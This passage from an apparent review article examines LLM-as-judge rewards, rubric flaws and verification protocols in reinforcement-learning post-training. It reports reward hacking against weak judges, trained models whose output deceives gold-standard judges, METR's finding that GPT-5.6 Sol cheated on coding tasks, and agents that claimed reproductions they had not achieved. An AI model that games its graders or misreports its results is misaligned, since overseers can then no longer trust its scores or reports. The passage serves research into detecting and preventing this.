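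Three reference judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the same responses against the same rubrics as the training judge, so any gap between their scores and the training judge's came from the judges. The reference judges never supplied a reward. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and calculated the rubric-weighted share that all three reference judges rejected.

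| Training judge and subject | Wrong credits before training, as a share of all criteria | Share of new credits that all three reference judges rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medical | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The two columns have different denominators, so the difference between 10.3% and 39% doesn't measure the effect of training. The rise from 39% to 65% is better evidence but still ambiguous, because a judge sometimes credits a criterion by chance, and these chance credits make up a larger share of new credits once a model stops improving.

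Other measurements support the reward-hacking explanation. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of training, while the reference judges' score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38, then fell to 0.36. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. (The paper reports a loss of 25% of the gain, but these scores give about 20%.) The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. Training with the weak judge improved the model at first, but the judge's score could not be used to tell when the improvement ended.

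Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in wrong credits when trained on the medical questions with GPT-4o-mini. But Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

They also compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject. The measure was macro-F1, which averages a judge's accuracy in identifying passes and fails and is 100 for perfect agreement. The reference judges scored 79.4 to 81.3, GPT-OSS-120B about 80, and GPT-4o-mini 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The reference judges were hardly closer to the experts than GPT-OSS-120B was. If they share GPT-OSS-120B's mistakes, the results of training with it look better than they should. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker and cheaper judge, scored 4 to 6 points lower on these fixed responses, which gave little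 warning of what happened in training.

The 53,447 wrong credits were mostly ordinary marking errors. In 36%, the judge gave credit for a multi-part criterion when the response met only some of the parts. In 35%, it gave credit for something the response never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related topic or concept in place of the precise one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many such errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both judges. The mix also barely changed during training, which mainly made existing kinds of error more common, as in the 2% example.

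### When the rubric is at fault

A judge that applies a rubric correctly can still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by comparing the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained model. The three reference judges preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% when they compared the responses without it.

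Without the rubric, the judges rated the trained model's responses as more complete (5.63 against 4.56 on a seven-point scale) but less factually correct (4.00 against 4.85) and much less concise (2.80 against 5.71). The overall rating fell from 4.91 to 3.89. The responses had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The rubrics encouraged this. About 90% of their weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list the facts a good answer should include than every way an answer could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that they have shown only a correlation and have not yet tested whether a better-balanced rubric would prevent the decline.

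The ratings without a rubric also come from language models, which were instructed to score a long list with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate response. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but a different wording might have produced a smaller preference for the untrained model.

If the result is right, a better judge can solve only part of the problem. Even if the judge verifies each criterion correctly, the rubric can still fail validation, like the specification that lets a sorting program return an empty list. Training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini reduced the fall in overall rating from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

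### A judge that reasons, and output that misleads it

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that return a score directly with judges that first reason in writing. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the "gold-standard" judge and scored responses from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models as the judges to reproduce its scores, and the reasoning judges also learned from its written reasoning. They then used the small judges to train three other models for up to 1,200 steps, and had the gold-standard judge score those models' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

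Most models trained against non-reasoning judges eventually received the maximum score from those judges, while their scores from the gold-standard judge collapsed. Larger judges only delayed this. When models were trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, their gold-standard scores kept rising as well.

Agreement on fixed responses would not have predicted this difference. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold-standard judge, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Giving the non-reasoning judge rubrics from the gold-standard judge raised its score to 89.7, but the models it trained still hacked their reward. Models trained by reasoning judges that had never seen the gold-standard judge's reasoning also hacked their reward.

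The reasoning judges were less successful than they seemed. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from a Llama model trained with one of these judges, and found that it consistently earned its high scores by misleading the gold-standard judge. Adding rules against such output to the gold-standard judge's prompt didn't solve the problem. The output also misled GPT-4.1, the judge in the public benchmark Arena-Hard. In creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred the small Llama model's output to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which placed the Llama model above several far stronger models.

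The reasoning judges had learned to imitate the gold-standard judge, so they probably shared some of its weaknesses. A model that learned to mislead them could also mislead the gold-standard judge, which was therefore not an independent test. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that some judges were misled much more easily and accepted answers without any content.

### Executed checks under the same pressure

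A model can learn to exploit errors in an executed check too, so flawed tests that cause little trouble in ordinary use can become a serious problem in training. Even with a sound formal verifier, training can favour programs that satisfy a weak specification without doing what was intended.

Even with a good test, someone may have to decide whether a model passed it legitimately. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, ran into this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR bases this estimate on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

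METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depends heavily on how METR treats those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
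| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The tasks' automatic scoring can't be used to choose between them, because whether a run counts as cheating depends on how the model reached its result. A person or a judge has to make that judgement from the record of the run. The evaluation can't show whether training caused the cheating, and METR notes that the prompts and task wording can also affect how often it happens.

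A check for cheating can have the same problem if its verdict is used as a reward. METR approves of OpenAI's practice of not training against a model's written reasoning, because such training could teach it to conceal its intentions. METR also says that a large drop in visible misconduct in future models could be a reason for more concern, since the models might have learned to evade detection.

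### What the proposed remedies have achieved

A judge that never supplies a reward can reveal when the training judge's scores stop reflecting quality, as Mahmoud and colleagues' reference judges did. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which proposes leaving out some criteria at random during training, also uses such a judge. It is stronger than the training judge, comes from another model family, and grades the responses every 20 steps, but the paper warns that it "is not ground truth". The gold-standard judge in Liu and colleagues' study didn't supply rewards either, and the trained model still misled it. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so that study doesn't show whether a judge from another developer would also have been misled.

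Researchers can test such warning methods on a judge with known faults. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in a judge, which let them identify when a model began to exploit those biases. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the model write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. This gap closely tracked the reference judges' score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two measures reached their best values within 100 training steps of each other. The gap helps a developer decide when to stop training, but it can't reveal a fault in the rubric.

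A developer can also use several judges to set the reward. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a small model with rewards from two judges. When the reward was the average of the ratings from Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, the model scored 0.307 on HealthBench, between the 0.296 and 0.338 it scored when trained with each judge alone. Ignoring responses on which the two ratings differed by more than 1.2 points on a five-point scale raised the score to 0.347. The best result, 0.364, came from using DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini with the same filter and giving more weight to the more certain rating. Training with the best single judge gave 0.339.

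GPT-4o-mini had graded all these results, so *Judging the Judges* repeated the grading with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family. The two-judge method still came first and lost 0.9 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for a model trained with GPT-4o-mini alone and 5.1 for one trained with GPT-4o. The scores of the latter two models had evidently depended in part on having a GPT model as the grader.

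The evidence for ensembles is promising but not yet strong. On multiple-choice science questions with known answers, the best ensemble led by only 0.412 to 0.406, a statistically insignificant difference. In one series of HealthBench tests, filtering out 5% of responses raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but filtering out 2% lowered it to 0.273. Removing so few responses is unlikely to do that much harm, so chance differences between training runs may be as large as the reported gains. The runs also lasted only 100 steps, whereas the Llama model whose output Liu and colleagues examined was trained for about 1,100. The filter can't catch a mistake that both judges make.

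People can label fresh outputs as training proceeds. In Liu and colleagues' study, reading 100 outputs exposed a problem that two strong judges had missed. A small sample can reveal false passes once they are common. If 5% of passed answers are wrong, a random sample of 59 passed answers has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer, though the reader still has to recognise it. But none of these studies tested regular relabelling as a remedy, and Mahmoud and colleagues' expert labels covered responses from GPT-4 models, not from the models they trained. Fresh labels also prevent exploitation only if someone stops the training or repairs the check when the labels reveal a problem.

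### Robustness as a claim about a use

Proof theorists would include robustness in the meaning of verification, because their bound on false passes has to hold for any prover. There is a good argument for doing the same in AI, because developers often call a reward "verifiable" when they are about to train a model on it, and an error rate that may not hold during training is of little use to them.

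A definition of "verifiable" that required robustness to optimization would exclude most of the checks that people now call verifiable, including ordinary test suites. It would also exclude a judge with well-measured errors that grades a finished model once. If nobody has used that judge to train or select the model, the model hasn't been pushed towards outputs the judge gets wrong, so error rates measured on similar outputs are still informative. It is better to treat robustness as a separate claim about a particular use of the check.

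A developer could report, for example, that a judge passes at most 4% of wrong answers from models that have never trained on its verdicts. To use the judge as a reward, the developer would need to make a new claim, specifying the trained model, the length of the training and the source of the labels for the model's latest outputs. That claim covers only the training that has already happened, unless the check has an error bound that holds for every producer. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the gold-standard scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, so labels collected at step 600 might have given little warning of the model's outputs by step 1,100.

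## Combining a judge with executed checks

A model in training can exploit a judge's errors only where the judge makes a decision. Developers can therefore limit this exploitation by giving the judge fewer and smaller decisions and leaving the rest to code. The table compares four designs that do this.

| Design | What a model still decides | What runs as a procedure | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
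| Extract, then execute | Which value the item states | Code compares the value with a hidden target | Wrong extraction, wrong target |
| Judging with evidence | Which records matter and what they show | Scripts recompute results from saved files | False or incomplete records, misreadings |
| Formal proof checking | How to write the claim in a formal language | A proof checker tests every step | A formal claim that differs from the intended one |
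| Bounded questioning | Which extra questions to ask | Prescribed checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim | False passes, up to a chosen limit, and false fails |

### Extracting a value and comparing it in code

Suppose a model has to read a photograph of a departure board and tell a traveller when the last train leaves. The answer is 18:15, and the model replies "at a quarter past six this evening". A matcher that searches for "18:15" would wrongly fail this reply. A judge can handle the different wording, but it might also pass a vague reply if it is shown the right answer. Instead, a developer can have a language model extract the time from the reply without seeing the target, so it can't copy the answer, and then have code compare the extracted time with the target.

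In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this design, which they call RLR3, to train models that answer questions about images. Each question has its own rubric. If a criterion concerns a value that code can compare, such as a time, a formula, a list or a position in the image, a language model extracts the value from the response and code scores it. Otherwise the same language model judges the response against a written reference and awards 0, ½ or 1. The language model doesn't see the image in either role, because if it did, it could work out the answer itself and credit a response that never states it.

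Yu and colleagues also forbid rubrics that present a judgement as if it were a value. The language model would still be making the decision if a rubric asked it whether a response correctly describes a man in a red hat beside a bicycle, recorded the answer "true", and had code confirm that "true" equals "true".

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three public sets of image questions and compared RLR3 with ordinary RLVR. The model's average score on 15 benchmarks was 73.5 before training, 76.4 to 77.4 after RLVR and 77.7 to 78.2 after RLR3. RLR3 led on all three training sets, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. For each result, they picked the saved version, out of ten, with the best average on those same benchmarks, so the scores for both methods are probably a little high. RLR3 also rewards intermediate steps that RLVR ignores, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead came from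 using code to check individual criteria.

An audit of the scoring model tests that more directly. It used 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 faulty ones that language models had written.

| Version of the scoring model | Accuracy on ordinary responses | False passes: no final answer | False passes: wrong but plausible | False passes: written to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code where possible, target hidden | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
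| Target no longer hidden | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No code, model scores everything | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Adding code lowered the false-pass rate on the faulty responses in the table by 15% to 24%. This gain is modest, but it matters because training rewards every false pass. A developer who tested only ordinary responses would see no reason to prefer code.

Extraction can also introduce errors. On responses written to deceive, the false-pass rate was 21.4% for criteria that went through extraction and 13.7% for those the judge decided. The two groups contain different criteria, so this doesn't show that a judge would have handled the first group better. Some of the deceptive responses gave a complicated formula and claimed that it simplifies to the expected result, without stating the result. If the extractor fills in the missing result, the code correctly compares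 a value that isn't in the response.

A developer could have code confirm that the extracted text appears in the response. That would catch invented values, but it would also reject "6:15" when the response says "a quarter past six", and it wouldn't help when a response mentions several clock times without choosing one. Language models also produced the audit's labels and the rubrics, so human labelers might find higher or lower error rates.

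### What a mixed total can claim

Suppose the rubric for the traveller's question has four criteria worth ten points.

| Criterion | Points available | Who or what decides | Points awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the departure time as 18:15 | 3 | Extraction, then code | 3 |
| Gives the platform as 4 | 2 | Extraction, then code | 2 |
| Explains that the traveller's ticket is not valid before 18:00 | 3 | Judge | 3 |
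| Has a suitable tone for a worried traveller | 2 | Judge | 0 |

The total is 8 out of 10, with five points from code and three from the judge. The code establishes that the reply gives the right time and platform, provided that the extraction and the targets are right. The judge may be wrong about either of the other criteria, so without relying on it, the developer can say only that the reply deserves between 5 and 10 points. Calling the whole 8 "verified" would wrongly include the judge's three points.

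The developer can say more about an average over many replies if someone has measured the judge's errors. Suppose that, out of 1,000 replies, 90% give the right time and 80% the right platform. The judge passes 34% on the ticket criterion and 83% on tone. The average total is then

3 × 0.90 + 2 × 0.80 + 3 × 0.34 + 2 × 0.83 = 6.98.

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 on both criteria, correcting the judged pass rates lowers the ticket figure to 20% and raises the tone figure to 90%. The corrected average is 6.70. The developer has to correct each judged criterion separately, because the judge overstated one pass rate and understated the other.

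A well-chosen pass mark can also make the total more informative. A reply with the wrong time can score at most 7, so it could still pass if the pass mark were 7. If the pass mark is 8, every reply that passes has the right time, again provided the extraction is right.

Rubric authors don't always choose weights that protect the main requirement. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics tended to give more weight to the less essential criteria. GPT-5.5, acting as a panel of experts, judged which criteria were essential, so real experts might disagree about some of the ten.

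RLR3 gives the main requirements more weight, and it sets the reward to zero if a response fails any criterion marked as essential. This rule stops good marks elsewhere from hiding a serious failure. But when an essential criterion has no executable check, one false fail from the judge cancels all the points that code awarded.

### A judge that reads the logs

Some requirements concern how an agent reached a result, and comparing the result with a target value can't show whether the agent met them. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to reproduce results from 100 machine learning papers. For each paper, they chose in advance a target number, the experiment that should produce it, and the tolerance. For example, one agent had to reach 79.42% accuracy on a standard set of images. Code could easily compare the agent's number with the target, but the agent could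 have copied that number from the paper.

Claude Sonnet 5 therefore audits each run. It is instructed to treat the agent's report as unverified claims, trace every number to the computation that produced it, and check that the agent used the right data and settings. When the logs aren't enough to answer a question, the auditor writes and runs its own scripts. These can recompute an accuracy from the agent's saved outputs, but the auditor never repeats the experiment. The auditor gives a score from 0 to 10, and code counts 8 or more as a reproduction. Code also sets the score to zero if the auditor reports a serious violation, such as a copied number.

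The auditor still decides which files matter, whether the agent ran the right experiment and whether a violation occurred. It also writes new scripts for each audit, so nobody has tested them as a developer can test a fixed suite. But a script is easier to dispute than an opinion, because an outsider who has the script and the saved outputs can rerun it.

Three people graded the 396 runs that had started, one person per run, without seeing the auditor's scores. Salunkhe and colleagues measured agreement on which runs had reproduced their result with the F1 score:

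F1 = 2 × (runs passed by both) / (runs passed by the auditor + runs passed by people).

The F1 score was 0.82, and the auditor passed 73 runs. If people also passed 73, they and the auditor both passed about 60 runs, and each passed about 13 that the other rejected. Some of these differences may be human mistakes. Only one person graded each run, so we can't tell from the study how often two people would have agreed.

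The auditor did more than repeat the agents' own conclusions. The agents claimed success in 128 runs, but the auditor passed only 73. It passed 10 runs by MiniMax-M2.7, which had claimed 43 successes, and 27 by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had claimed only 19.

The remaining errors depend partly on the records. An auditor that never repeats the experiment might be unable to detect false outputs that an agent saved with a matching log. Some fails are also hard to interpret. In 76 runs, the agent carried out the experiment faithfully but got a number outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell whether these results came from the agent's mistakes, chance variation or differences in hardware.

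### An auditor that relays conclusions

Access to the original records matters because an auditor that reads only reports may adopt their conclusions. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain in which six agents each completed one step and filed a report. Arslan planted a fault at one of the first five steps and asked another language model, acting as the auditor, where the fault had entered. An agent that raised an alarm described what it had observed and named the step it suspected.

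The table shows how often the auditor found the right step when GPT-4.1 mini played the six agents. Guessing among the five steps would be right 20% of the time.

| What the auditor read | Some agent had named the right step | No agent had named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with the suspected step | 70.5% | 4.1% |
| Same reports without the suspected step | 55.7% | 45.2% |
| Original documentation | 76.7% | 60.3% |

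The auditor found the right step in 60.3% of the second group from the documentation, so lack of ability can't explain the 4.1%. Deleting the suspected step left the agents' observations in place and recovered most of the difference. Deletion has a cost when the agents are right, however. If w is the share of cases in which no agent names the right step, deletion changes accuracy by

41.2w − 14.7(1 − w) percentage points,

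which is positive when w is above about 26%. For the GPT-4.1 mini agents, w was 59.5%. When Claude Haiku 4.5 played the agents, it was about 27%, close to that version's break-even point, and deletion barely changed overall accuracy.

A stronger auditor, Claude Sonnet 5, had the same problem. Arslan tested this model, which audits runs in RECLAIM, on 200 cases in which no GPT-4.1 mini agent had named the right step. It was right in 13.5% of them when the reports included the suspected step and in 52.5% when they didn't. Accuracy therefore depends on what a developer gives the auditor as well as on the choice of model.

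The auditor also passed on false alarms. When an agent reported a fault that didn't exist, the auditor named an innocent company in 34.4% of cases with GPT-4.1 mini agents and 62.6% with Claude agents. When there was no fault and no agent reported one, it named no company in 7,996 cases. That was the correct result, so these cases don't show whether the auditor would detect a real fault that every agent had missed.

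Both the supply chain and the faults were artificial, and Arslan describes the analysis of the deleted line as exploratory. But the benefit recurred in a simulated software-delivery chain, where deletion had no measurable downside. A developer could also keep the producer's conclusion and show it to the auditor only after the auditor has reached a verdict from the records.

### Translating a proof or grading it as written

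A proof checker such as Lean needs both the claim and the proof in a formal language. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, a 2023 method, turns an informal proof into smaller formal goals that a proof assistant can check exactly, as Zhang and colleagues describe in their work on interactive proofs. If the translated proof contains a mistake, the checker rejects it, so the usual result is a false fail. A mistake in the translated claim is more dangerous, because the checker may accept a valid proof of a different claim.

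The claim "a − b is never negative for whole numbers a and b" is false, because 3 − 5 is −2. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If a model translates the claim into Lean using natural numbers, Lean will accept a proof of the translation. The proof is sound, but it doesn't support the original claim.

Formal checking still saves the reader a great deal of work, because even if a proof runs to many pages, the reader only has to compare the formal claim and its definitions with the original claim. A developer could give that comparison to a judge, but then how far a pass supports the original claim would depend on the judge's accuracy.

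Other developers skip the translation and have a model grade the proof as written. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), with the stated aim of "self-verifiable" reasoning. It trained a grader to list the faults in a proof and award 0, ½ or 1. It then trained a model to write proofs, rewarding it for high grades and for assessing its own proofs accurately.

During training, the grader could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score for an invented reason. DeepSeek therefore added a second-level check, in which a model reads the grader's report and decides whether the faults exist and justify the score. A rejection that survives this check has a reason that another model accepts. The check is much less useful when the grader passes a proof, because if the grader overlooks a gap and lists no faults, the second model has no claimed fault to test.

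DeepSeek partly addressed this by grading each new proof several times and labelling it correct only if no attempt found a fault that the second-level check confirmed. Repeated grading can catch a fault that the grader sometimes misses, but not one that it always misses. "Self-verifiable" therefore means that the model has learned to look for faults in its own proofs, not that anyone has a bound on how many it misses.

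Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. In a prover–verifier game, one model learns to produce solutions and a weaker one learns to assess them. According to Zhang and colleagues, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found that this training also made solutions easier to check for people with limited time. That may reduce a reviewer's mistakes, but it doesn't set an upper limit on them.

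Amit and colleagues (2025) keep the verifier fixed instead. In their Self-Proving Models, people specify the verifier by hand, and it sends the trained model queries about each answer. The verifier must be sound against every prover, so training the model can't make it accept false answers more often than its soundness bound allows. Amit and colleagues separately measure how often the model produces a true answer that the verifier accepts, over a distribution of inputs.

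### Accepting a claim after enough checks

Zhang and colleagues' own protocol doesn't train anything. It lets a reviewer with limited time question a model about a claim and accept it after enough passed checks. Each check needs a known maximum probability q of passing a false claim when the reviewer performs it correctly. It also needs a known minimum probability c that the reviewer does perform it correctly. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

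q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

This formula allows for the worst case, in which every check that the reviewer gets wrong passes the false claim.

The reviewer starts with M = 1 and divides M by q̄ after each passed check. The reviewer rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it when M reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable probability of accepting a false claim. For q = 0.5, c = 0.98 and δ = 0.05, each pass multiplies M by about 1.96, and the threshold is 20. M is about 14.8 after four passes and 29 after five, so the reviewer accepts after the fifth.

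The soundness result is that, for every false claim and every strategy the model might use,

Pr[M ever reaches 1/δ] ≤ δ.

If the claim is false, each check divides M by q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise sets it to zero, so M's expected value after the check is no higher than its value before. Since M starts at 1 and is never negative, it reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20. This bound holds even if the checks are not independent or the model adapts its answers to earlier questions.

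The completeness result concerns true claims and an honest model. Let a be the minimum probability that the model answers a question adequately. If K passed checks are enough and fit within the reviewer's budget, then

Pr[the reviewer accepts] ≥ (a₁c₁)(a₂c₂) … (a_K c_K).

If a is 0.99 and c is 0.98 in every round, the reviewer accepts a true claim with probability at least 86% after five checks. Each further check lowers this guarantee, so perhaps only a few review lengths, or none, meet the targets for both kinds of error.

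In one example, Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to check the product of two 20 × 20 matrices. The person aims to accept a false product at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time.

| Review | False product accepted, at most | True product accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five rounds of Freivalds' test | 3.3% | 91.1% |

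Five rounds meet both targets. Four would accept too many false products, and six would no longer guarantee that enough true ones are accepted. A full multiplication is exact when the person makes no mistakes, but it is harder to do. These figures depend on assumptions, not yet tested on people, about how demanding each task is. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as Zhang and colleagues assumed, it would also meet both targets.

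Random checks of a conference schedule need far more rounds. With 100 requirements, c = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the claim must pass 332 checks. A correct schedule is then guaranteed only a 0.9³³² chance of being accepted, which is less than one in a quadrillion. Checking all 100 requirements once would be much more sensible.

### Which tasks can supply a bound

The bound on false passes has to come from the structure of the task. Drawing requirements at random from a complete list gives such a bound, as does the algebra behind Freivalds' test. An exact checker, such as a proof assistant, can give a bound of zero for the formal claim if the checker is sound.

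A language model could replace the reviewer only if a bound on how often it accepts wrong answers held for every prover strategy, and test results don't provide such a bound. In stress tests, Zhang and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as verifier, accepted 6.1% of the defences. When the instructions also said that the verifier was a smaller model and that the defence should stay convincing, Haiku accepted 9.1%, though the difference could be due to chance.

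If a developer took 9.1% as q̄ for each conversation, two passes would be enough under the formula to accept a claim with δ = 0.05. But on a harder set of questions, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no instructions to deceive, the same verifier accepted 32.1% of wrong initial answers unchanged and 25.0% of right ones, so its acceptance wasn't evidence that an answer was right.

A model can still help to choose questions without weakening the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues mix free questions with prescribed random checks. If a prescribed check comes up with probability λ and exposes a false claim with probability at least ρ, then

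q = 1 − λρ,

even if the free questions never expose anything. For example, a program could run Freivalds' test in half the rounds on average and let a language model choose the questions in the others. This gives q = 0.75, so with a program that makes no mistakes, acceptance at δ = 0.05 takes 11 passed rounds instead of 5. The prover must not be able to tell which kind of question it is answering. The model's questions may expose an error sooner, but the bound depends entirely on the test.

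Many tasks that developers give to judges have no such test. Zhang and colleagues exclude preferences, creative work and contested judgements because these lack a usable standard of truth. They also exclude claims whose evidence is unavailable and claims about how a program behaves on every input, though a formal verifier can settle some of the latter.

Other researchers have obtained guarantees for tasks that involve human judgement by treating a person's judgements as correct by definition. Zhang and colleagues report that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) and Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) write such a task as a computation that occasionally asks a person for a judgement. An algorithm can then catch a false claim about the result by asking the person only a few questions. If a developer used a language model to answer those questions, the guarantee would cover agreement with the model's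 judgements, including the wrong ones.
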